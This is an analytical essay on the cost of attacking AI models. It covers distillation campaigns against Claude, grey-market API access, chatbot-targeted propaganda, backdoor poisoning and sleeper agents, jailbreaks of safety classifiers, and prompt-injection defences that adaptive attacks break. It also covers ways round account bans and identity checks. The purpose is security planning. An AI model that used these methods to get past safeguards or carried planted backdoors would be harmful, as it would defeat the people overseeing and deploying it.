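zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, a blog post about the February campaigns, assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, which was the price of output from Anthropic's most expensive model. That comes to 20 cents per exchange and $3.2 million in total. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and arrives at 150 to 400 billion tokens altogether. At the same price, those would cost $3.75 million to $10 million.

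But the attackers probably paid far less than the list price. Qian (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass requests from China to American models through accounts registered elsewhere. They usually sell access at 70–90% below the official price. Operators collect free sign-up credits, split subscriptions among many users, and sometimes use accounts bought with stolen cards. The table applies a 90% discount.

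| Campaigns | List price | At 10% of list price |
|---|---|---|
| February report, 16 million exchanges | $3.2–10 million | $320,000–1 million |
| September report, 190 million exchanges | $38–119 million | $3.8–12 million |

These estimates price every token at the output rate, which makes them too high because prompts cost less than answers. But they leave out staff, the attackers' own computers and any payments for data that others had collected.

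Even so, the February campaigns probably cost at least several hundred times as much as Alpaca. They collected about 300 times as many exchanges. Lambert's token estimate is 1,000 to 2,700 times the size of the largest imitation dataset used by Gudibande and colleagues, who had thought a broad copy would require roughly that increase.

A transfer station offers cheap access but can secretly substitute a weaker model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one. A company that trains on those answers has to check them or accept worse data.

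Some attackers, however, got their prompts for free and had customers who could help pay for the queries. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and kept at least some for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes measuring an attacker's budget by the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts, and treats computing on the attacker's own machines as free. That suits a defender, who controls only access to the model. But for a company with millions of users, distinct prompts cost almost nothing, and its own computing may be the larger expense. Lambert points out that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.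 The company has to generate those attempts itself.

### What the campaigns copied

Alpaca copied a style, and s1 improved one kind of reasoning. The 2026 campaigns targeted more commercially valuable skills, such as writing software and working through long tasks with tools, but how much of those skills they obtained is much less certain.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data, which they do not estimate. At 20 cents per exchange, it would have taken 28 million exchanges for DeepSeek's query costs alone to double the $5.6 million.

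Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He thinks the February exchanges could have meaningfully improved Moonshot's and MiniMax's models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's outputs makes the student worse, so using them well requires separate research. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that such data gives a reasoning model a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

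*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the distillation campaigns that the agencies date to "at least late 2024", although earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP warns that the scores don't show what caused the narrowing.

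The best evidence would be a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the harvested exchanges. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The campaigns show what companies were willing to spend on a copy, which may be more or less than a good copy costs.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

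The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots by filling the web with text. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and social media channels. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

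That result does not show that anyone poisoned a model's training data. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it finds, even if the article had no effect on its parameters. Some of the answers in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda sites, which suggests that search was at least partly responsible.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mostly in answers about obscure topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, and the researchers attributed them to this lack of coverage rather than to successful manipulation of the models. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different questions, and some of NewsGuard's posed as requests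 from people who wanted to spread the false claims.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a propaganda network poisoning a deployed chatbot's training data. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm one, because developers rarely disclose their training data and a tester would have to rule out web search as the source of the propaganda.

The network's budget is not public either, but the text is cheap to produce. Alber and colleagues paid $5 for 2,000 false medical articles, and at that price 3.6 million would cost about $9,000. Copying existing articles could cost even less. This agrees with the laboratory finding that writing the poison is a minor expense. Filling a gap in search results is probably easier than poisoning training data, because it can work as soon as a search engine lists the page and the text doesn't have to get past data filters or keep its effect through later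 training.

### The methods attackers choose

Security researchers had noticed by 2022 that real attackers prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published that year by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, contrasted the mathematical optimisation common in research papers with what companies saw in practice. In one case, phishing pages fooled a commercial detector with tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos.

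Surveys are less useful for counting attacks, because many organisations would not recognise one. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. If such a group reports few incidents, that is weak evidence that few took place.

The newer cases in Anthropic's September report mostly fit the same pattern. One operator ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people, and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The operator didn't need an elaborate jailbreak, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Members of a criminal group used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

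Attackers also move to easier targets. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its newest safeguards worked, but the case suggests that the cost of attacking the best-defended model matters little to an attacker who would settle for another.

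Some attackers searched systematically, much as researchers do. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 20 cents per request, the search would have cost about $2,400, or far less on the grey market. Either amount is a tiny fraction of the cost of a campaign with millions of exchanges.

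### Laboratory prices and the grey market

Evidence from real attacks contradicts laboratory prices most clearly on query fees. Researchers usually pay the official rate, while attackers can pay a tenth of it on the grey market, or nothing if they use a stolen API key. At the grey-market rate, the $330 in fees for UK AISI's automated attack might fall to about $33.

Account bans raise an attacker's costs, and UK AISI's test did not include them. The distillation campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. At that rate, an attack with 660,000 queries would need about 1,000 accounts. A real jailbreaking campaign would probably need more, because this kind of attack constantly triggers the classifiers, while distillation requests can look like normal work.

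Replacing accounts costs money, but the market has adapted to each new check. When Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents and live photographs in April 2026, intermediaries could already supply forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check. Qian mentions that iris scans collected for a different identity system had earlier sold for under $30 each. If a verified account cost $30, 1,000 of them would cost $30,000, about 90 times the query fees that UK AISI reported. An attacker who rents access from a transfer station shares that expense with the station's other customers, at least until the provider shuts down the whole pool of accounts.

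## Why the estimates erred

Some published estimates made attacks look too cheap by leaving out the cost of accounts, and others made them look too expensive by counting the hours of hundreds of volunteers who failed. Of the thirteen estimates in the table below, eight overstated the cost of an attack, at least as people used them. Three understated it, and two held up.

The ratio is the estimate divided by the later figure, so a number above 1 means the attack turned out cheaper than estimated. A dash means no fair ratio exists.

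| Target | Estimate | Later result | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 260 billion training tokens | Zhang and colleagues, 2024: 0.001% of the text, or about 1,550 documents | Souly and colleagues, 2025: 250 documents | 6 | Too high when applied to large models |
| Copying a network with 210 parameters | Rival method: 4.2 million queries | Carlini and colleagues, 2020: 66,000 queries | 64 | Too high |
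| Extracting memorised text from GPT-2 | 2021: 600 passages | 2023: 165,628 sequences | up to 276 | Too high |
| Measuring the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Carlini and colleagues, 2024: $200–800 | Finlayson and colleagues, 2024: under $1,000 | about 1 | Held |
| Extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer | Carlini and colleagues, 2024: $2,000 (projected) | With the cheapest method blocked: about $20,000 (projected) | 0.1 | Too low after a patch |
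| Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model | Lermen and colleagues, 2023: under $200 | Volkov, 2024: under $2.50 | 80, partly from accounting | Too high |
| Undoing a tamper-resistant safeguard | Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024: hundreds of steps | O'Brien and colleagues, 2026: a few dozen steps | about 10 | Too high |
| Breaking twelve published defences | Original papers: success rates mostly near zero | Nasr and colleagues, 2025: above 90% for most | – | Too high |
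| Universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers | Sharma and colleagues, 2025: none in 3,000 hours | Cunningham and colleagues, 2026: 27 hours per success | – | Too high for a skilled person |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | Timm and colleagues, 2026: over $14,200 | UK AISI, 2026: some within hours | – | Too high for specialists |
| Automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers | Davies and colleagues, 2026: $330 | Reproducing it took an expert several weeks | – | Too low for most attackers |
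| Imitating a leading chatbot | Taori and colleagues, 2023: under $600 | Gudibande and colleagues, 2023: no gain in general ability | – | Held for style, too low for abilities |
| Controlling 0.01% of an image dataset for a year | Carlini and colleagues, 2023: $60 | Optional integrity checks added, no new price | – | Held for unchecked downloads |

### Errors that made attacks look expensive

The backdoor estimate used the wrong unit, a share of the training data instead of a number of documents. The choice mattered even within the dataset used in the 2024 experiments, because Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 5% of it. If the required share were fixed, backdooring a model trained on the whole dataset would take 20 times as much poisoned material as they used.

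Anthropic's 3,000 hours became an overestimate only when people treated a failed test as proof of the least any attacker would need.

A mathematical proof of that kind is sometimes possible, as it is for copying a logistic regression model. Cryptographers aim for something comparable and, as Nasr and colleagues explain, typically define security against every attacker with limited computing power. None of the safeguards in the table has such a guarantee.

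Many of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-examined looked strong because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. One, Spotlighting, marks the trusted parts of a prompt so that the model gives them more weight. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Prepared attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the online competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

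Nasr and colleagues trace this weak testing to earlier research on image classifiers, where a simple program that needed little computation could break a defence better than any person. Researchers then tried similar programs on language models, but these are slow, need a lot of computation, and are routinely outperformed by skilled people. One well-known program makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Using that much computation doesn't necessarily make the attack strong, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against a skilled person.

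Headlines can omit which attacks a figure covers. The figure in VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* matches the result for prepared prompts, not the result for people who could adapt their attacks.

Estimates scaled up from small models can be too high or too low for larger ones. The rival method in the table needed about 20,000 queries per parameter to copy the network with 210 parameters. At that rate, copying the digit-reading network with 100,000 parameters would have taken 2 billion queries, but the newer attack needed about 3 million. Even the newer attack's own rate on the small network, about 314 queries per parameter, would have given a figure ten times too high. For a large language model, any figure calculated this way is too low, because the attack doesn't work on such models at all.

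### Errors that made attacks look cheap

The $330 estimate for UK AISI's automated attack excludes the cost of developing it. If development took one person six months, as assumed earlier, the first use would cost about 150 to 290 times as much as each later one. Davies and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may have smaller budgets and would struggle to implement the attack. The $330 estimate is therefore not evidence that the classifiers failed at their intended purpose.

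The main omission from the backdoor figures is what it takes to get poisoned text into the training data. At the price in the medical misinformation experiment, writing the 250 documents would cost about $2, but getting that many texts into a dataset through web comments could take about 190,000 attempts. There seems to be no published price for getting poisoned examples into fine-tuning data, where a few dozen can be enough. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers have done less work on how practical this would be.

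Whether an attack works can also depend on the access the attacker is assumed to have. In the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, Hubinger and others planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, and the backdoors could survive later safety training. Zhang and colleagues planted a refusal backdoor through pretraining text alone, which is more realistic for an outsider, and it did not survive later safety training. A planner who used the 2024 experiments to judge web poisoning would have underestimated its difficulty.

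Bans and verification are missing from many jailbreak prices, including the $58 that Timm and colleagues report for Grok 4.5.

The $600 figure for imitating a chatbot was misleading because people used "copying a model" to mean both copying its style and copying its abilities. The word "backdoor" likewise covers both making a model produce gibberish and hijacking an agent that operates a computer, though hijacking an agent seems much harder.

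The estimates also depend on when researchers measure success. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor worked almost every time right after they planted it in Pythia, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. An amount of poison that works at first may therefore be too little for a backdoor that has to last until the developer releases the model.

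### Falling prices and new methods

Some estimates were right when researchers published them but went out of date because prices changed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower rate of five- to tenfold a year. Over two years, the cost would fall 25-fold at the lowest of these rates and about 169-fold at the highest.

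The cost of reaching a given benchmark score also falls unevenly. It falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The decline is faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than for games such as chess (7- to 10-fold). Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Attackers benefit most when a cheaper model can take over part of the work, such as judging answers. In *AutoRISE*, discovering jailbreaks cost $116 in model fees, and judging took 54–72% of that. If the price of judging fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, the total would be $39 to $58, a third to a half of the original. Queries to a particular target get cheaper only if its developer cuts the price. There is no reason to expect wages or the price of verified accounts to follow the same trend.

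The best available model keeps improving, so attackers who want to copy it have to match a higher standard over time. The Alpaca team paid almost $500 for 52,000 instructions and answers in 2023. If prices fell 13-fold each year, material of the same quality would have cost about 23 cents three years later. But the companies that copied Claude wanted one of the best models of 2026, and they probably paid far more than the Alpaca team.

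New methods can cut costs much more suddenly than a steady annual decline does. The reported cost of removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model fell 80-fold in nine months, partly because methods improved and partly because the later figure counted fewer expenses. Even a 13-fold annual decline would have reduced it only about sevenfold in that time.

A single new technique can lower the cost of an attack as much as a year of falling prices. In a test on a simple classifier, Davies and colleagues found that their attack was five times faster on average with its central technique for choosing informative test cases than without it.

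Prices also rise when defenders respond, although a patch may block only one version of an attack. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected that developers had blocked the exact wording of well-known ones but that the underlying ideas still worked. A new model isn't necessarily harder to attack in every domain. The expert-built candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

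Better methods reduce defenders' costs as well, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the company's redesigned system "dramatically cheaper to run".

AI systems already help to develop attacks. In one of Nasr and colleagues' methods, a language model generates variations of the most promising attacks. In another, a model generates attacks and learns from their scores. This second method succeeded 98% of the time against a defence called RPO, compared with 96% for a purely mathematical search.

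But no study seems to track the cost of AI-developed attacks over time, so applying the 13-fold rate to them would be a guess.

### Which results researchers publish

Researchers have little incentive to publish a failure to beat an earlier cost estimate, because the failure may show only that they weren't skilled enough. Suppose 100 teams each try to beat a different estimate and 20 succeed. If all 20 publish but only one in ten of the other teams does, 71% of the 28 published results will show that the estimate was too high, even though only 20% of all the attempts did.

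Companies have the opposite incentive, to publicise the tests their safeguards passed. Comparing a company's cost estimate with a later attack may therefore match an unusually favourable test with an unusually successful attacker, and so exaggerate the typical error.

The sample is also small, and the same people produced much of it. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the estimate, the later test or both in seven of the thirteen rows. Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both of the backdoor studies. This overlap has an advantage, because Souly and colleagues reproduced the earlier attack closely enough to make the results comparable. But it also means the table largely reflects which problems a few researchers found interesting, and they probably chose targets they suspected were weak.

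We therefore can't infer from the eight overestimates among thirteen how often attack cost estimates run too high in general. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that all four estimates based on failed or limited attacks were too high as predictions of what a better attacker would need. These were the estimates for the tamper-resistant safeguard and the twelve defences, Anthropic's 3,000 hours and FAR.AI's $14,200.

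Of the other nine estimates, which start from an attack that someone had carried out or worked out in detail, four were too high, three were too low and two held. Selection could also have produced some of the difference between the two groups. But there is good reason to expect that difference in any sample, because only a successful attack proves a bound on the price.

### The price of breaking SHA-1

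Cryptographers made a more accurate forecast about SHA-1, a once-standard method of computing hashes. An attacker defeats SHA-1 by producing a collision, two different files with the same hash. The attacker can then get someone to sign a harmless document and attach the signature to a harmful one.

*When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (Schneier, 2012) presents a calculation by Jesse Walker of Intel. Walker started from an attack that needed about 2<sup>60</sup> SHA-1 operations, multiplied this by the processor time for each operation, and priced the total at Amazon's rental rates. He assumed that rental fees would stay constant while processors doubled in power every 18 months, so the price of the attack would fall by three quarters every three years. The table compares his forecast with later figures, with the forecast values for 2017 and 2020 filled in at the same rate of decline.

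| Year | 2012 forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 (new projection) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000–560,000 (main phase of the first collision) |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | about $11,000 (improved attack) |

Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, estimated that the main phase of their attack would cost $560,000 at Amazon's list price, or $110,000 for an attacker who waited for discounted capacity. This phase would normally take about 2.5 times as much work, but the team was lucky. An earlier phase took about 3,600 years of processor-core time, which would add roughly $310,000 at an assumed one cent per core-hour. With average luck and both phases included, an attacker would have paid about $590,000 at the discounted rate, roughly twice the forecast. At list price, the total would have been about six times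 the forecast.

This accuracy was also partly luck, because Walker's errors roughly cancelled out. Walker assumed about 16,000 processor cycles per SHA-1 operation, while the speeds that Stevens and colleagues report imply about 220. But their attack took the equivalent of 2<sup>63.1</sup> operations, almost nine times Walker's figure, and a commenter on Schneier's post thought the server Walker described was about ten times as powerful as anything Amazon rented at that price. Because Walker had written out every assumption, readers questioned both the cycle count and the rental price within about an hour.

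The cost of breaking SHA-1 was easier to estimate than the cost of breaking a chatbot's safeguards. Researchers had already worked out an attack on paper and estimated how many operations it needed, so the cost depended largely on the price of computing. They had also practised on shortened versions of SHA-1, which has 80 steps. The work needed to produce collisions rose from 2<sup>35</sup> operations for 64 steps to 2<sup>57.7</sup> for 75. SHA-1 itself never changed, and nobody could ban an attacker for trying to break it. There was also no dispute that success meant finding two different files with the same hash.

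The AI estimate that held up best was for measuring the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it had some of the same advantages. The task has a defined procedure and an exact answer. However, OpenAI could change the model's API, while the designers of SHA-1 could not change the algorithm.

New methods also made cryptographic forecasts inaccurate. Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2<sup>80</sup> operations. An attack published in 2005 needed 2<sup>69</sup>, about 2,000 times fewer, and one published in 2013 needed 2<sup>61</sup>, a further 256 times fewer. Computing would have become only about 40 times cheaper over those eight years at Walker's rate of decline. After the first real collision, better methods cut the work another 11-fold, which largely explains why the 2020 price was so far below the forecast.

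Walker's forecast worked as well as it did because it estimated the cost of an attack that had already been worked out in theory. By contrast, the decisive attack on MD5, an older hash function, came as a surprise. In 2004, a project to find an MD5 collision by brute force stopped before finishing when other researchers produced collisions with a new method. By 2017, a decent smartphone could find an MD5 collision in a reasonable time.

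## How attack costs should inform security planning

Schneier's 2012 post warned people still using SHA-1 more than four years before the first collision. AI attack costs could be useful in the same way if planners knew which attackers a price would stop and how long that price would hold. Even a price of $14,200, FAR.AI's figure for a universal jailbreak, offers little security. One proposal for judging safeguards assumes a novice attacker may have almost $30,000, enough to pay that price twice. The price would also drop to $1,000 in about a year if it fell as fast as AI costs have fallen in general.

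### When an attack is worthwhile

In the simplest account, an attack is worth attempting when:

> chance of success × value of success > total cost

A defence deters only attackers whose expected gain lies between the old total cost of an attack and the new one. The total cost includes development, access and the other parts described earlier, plus whatever the attacker would pay to avoid the risk of prosecution. A fraudster with a 10% chance of making $50,000 has an expected gain of $5,000, so raising the cost from $58 to $278 would not stop them.

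The rule doesn't work for ideological attackers, who are not trying to make a profit. They may spend everything they have, so a planner needs to estimate their money, time and skill instead.

States have large budgets, and each attack costs them less than outsiders might estimate. RAND, an American research organisation, explains this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing the theft of model parameters. A state that already has a way to take over the Chrome browser can use it many times, so its next attack costs far less than the $500,000 an analyst might estimate for buying or developing one.

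Other attackers can switch to a less secure model, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could try different models until one helps them. The cost that matters for public safety is therefore the lowest among all models good enough for the attacker's purpose. If Grok 4.5 is good enough, finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 with FAR.AI's tools, however well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their own models. Open-weight models may be even cheaper to attack, and Struppek and colleagues found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Strong safeguards matter most on a model with dangerous abilities that its competitors lack.

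Attackers can also switch methods. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how outsiders might steal an AI company's research secrets. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A high cost of extracting information through queries offers little protection if an attacker can get the same information from a former employee.

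### Budgets and thresholds

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, and the 2026 report reprints the categories with the same budgets.

| Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
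| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| Most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Each category has a matching security level, with a list of measures that experts consider the minimum for stopping attacks of that size.

The number of people an attack requires and the time they need can be more informative than the budget. A hobbyist could afford the $330 in queries for UK AISI's automated attack, but the attack took months to develop, which is closer to what a crime syndicate could manage. If somebody shared the tools, a professional hacker working alone might be able to use them.

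AI may also let small teams do what used to take large ones. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. The break-in doesn't show that they could have stolen a model, but it is a reason to doubt the attacker headcounts RAND set in 2024.

RAND designed these categories for parameter theft, and its 2024 report leaves out data poisoning. The report covers model extraction and distillation, but most of the experts RAND interviewed thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

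RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' safety policies often define security levels by the attackers a model must withstand. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, target less skilled attackers, so an attack that requires a specialist counts as a failure only if someone publishes a version novices can use.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their prices in July 2026, sets its threshold by attack method. To meet it, a model must resist well-known or easily discovered jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

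Timm and colleagues also call a safeguard weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs up to $5,000 and strong if it costs more. A lone professional with the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes could therefore afford to break some of the safeguards they call strong.

### From effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), three of them at UK AISI, show how a company could use the effort needed to get past its safeguards to estimate expected harm.

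The company first pays red teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Whenever it would have banned an account, it adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would leave the red teamers less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts, which determines the size of the penalty.

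Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long those people would persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. This gives the expected harm per year:

> attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The company calculates this figure with and without its guarded model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

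In this method, safeguards reduce harm by making attackers give up. Suppose a novice needs 20 days to get enough help from an unguarded model, and safeguards raise that to 50 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but 8% would persist for 50, the safeguards reduce the number who get enough help by 80%. The red team can measure the added 30 days, but the percentages depend on expert judgement.

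Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice who could cover FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 would probably still lack the tools that FAR.AI assumed the attacker had.

The team also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With its example figures, risk took three months to exceed the company's limit, because attackers needed time to make use of the answers. A company that responded within a month would therefore be in time, but a month would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

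Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts stays the same after a jailbreak appears, although publicity might attract more attackers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious about the idea. It accepts that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but calls for more research on how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

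### Bounties as prices

Some companies pay bounties for reported jailbreaks. If someone claims a bounty, the payment is an upper bound on the amount needed to get that person to find and report a jailbreak.

In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological threats from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that work on a wide range of requests, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) put Anthropic's maximum at $25,000. At that time, Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no programme, so neither offered a price to compare.

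The higher rewards could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the companies now consider them more harmful, or that the companies want more reports. OpenAI's general bug bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Because the reward also depends on how much damage a flaw could do, this doesn't show that such flaws are more than three times as hard to find as a universal jailbreak.

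Prize pools are even harder to interpret because the total is not the price of one jailbreak. For example, Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a model is secure, because skilled people may have decided it wasn't worth trying. Three weeks of work is worth $6,000 to $12,000 by the earlier estimate, so someone who expects to need that long would need at least a 12–24% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 bounty to justify the attempt. They might solve the problem and still win nothing if the company rejects the report.

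A programme's rules can also exclude most potential attackers. According to the forum post, OpenAI's earlier $25,000 programme was open for only about three months, to applicants with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity. It covered GPT-5.5 in a single desktop application, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that researchers may be afraid to report jailbreaks, because testing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies and legal protections may not clearly apply.

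A working attack can also exist without anyone claiming the bounty for it. UK AISI's automated attack would have met Anthropic's standard for a universal jailbreak, but the institute developed it in its own research and reported it directly to the company.

Black-market prices might be more informative, because they show what attackers actually pay. Clymer and colleagues suggest that companies buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. The seller could still sell copies to others, so this would help only if the company quickly blocked the jailbreaks it bought.

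### Giving an estimate an expiry date

A cost estimate needs an expiry date, because the attack may become cheaper. If the cost falls by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a given budget is:

> years = ln(current cost ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

If FAR.AI's $14,200 estimate was accurate in July 2026 and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the cost would reach a lone professional's $10,000 budget after about 50 days, in early September 2026. It would reach a hobbyist's $1,000 budget after ln 14.2 ÷ ln 13 = 1.03 years, around the end of July 2027.

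The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate. The lowest rate is Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' estimate of how fast better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of language model performance between 2012 and 2023.

| Assumed yearly fall | Time to reach $10,000 | Time to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 months | 29 months |
| 5-fold | 3 months | 20 months |
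| 13-fold | 7 weeks | 12 months |

None of these rates comes from measurements of attacks, and the target's developer might not cut the fees that make up the $14,200. Better safeguards can also raise the cost, as they did in UK AISI's timed tests.

A new attack method could also eliminate the safety margin immediately. If the chance of such a discovery were 30% a year, the margin would have about a 30% chance of disappearing before its calculated expiry date in July 2027. That date is therefore best used as a deadline for repeating the test. Planners should repeat it sooner if the model or its safeguards change, or if someone publishes a better attack.

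### Which defences raise which costs

Account bans and monitoring across many queries make search and access more expensive. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across large amounts of traffic, because its attack is difficult to stop by checking each conversation separately. Replacing banned accounts could cost ten times as much as the queries, by the rough calculation given earlier. But no one seems to have published a test of the attack on accounts that a company could ban. The main weakness of these defences is that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts or buy access on the grey market.

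Identity checks raise the price of each replacement account. At $30 per verified identity, 1,000 accounts would cost $30,000. But grey-market operators have already found ways around Anthropic's checks, and they can split the cost among many customers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that companies measure the checks' effect by paying a team to get past them and having experts account for illegal methods the team can't use.

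Data provenance means recording where training data came from and checking that nobody has changed it since. This makes access more expensive for someone who wants to poison the data. Published hashes block the $60 attack on image datasets if users check them, but they don't protect against a file that was false or malicious from the start, such as an article on a propaganda network's own website.

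Limiting what an interface reveals makes it harder for attackers to search for a working attack. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked an open model guarded by one classifier for requests and another for answers. A standard attack never got past the whole system on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack that dealt with the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of the same requests, but it depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 revealed that information at the time.

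Hiding the information would not have stopped the attack completely. McKenzie and colleagues also developed the attack on a similar system, without querying the target, and it still succeeded against the target on 33% of requests. The two figures don't measure exactly how much hiding the information helps, because the team had full access to the substitute system. They do support the strongest objection to interface limits, which is that attackers can develop their attacks on other systems.

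Rapid patching raises an attacker's cost per use because it spreads a jailbreak's development cost over fewer uses. In the earlier example with $100,000 of development, an attack costs $10,330 per use if the company blocks it after ten uses, compared with $430 if the company blocks it after a thousand.

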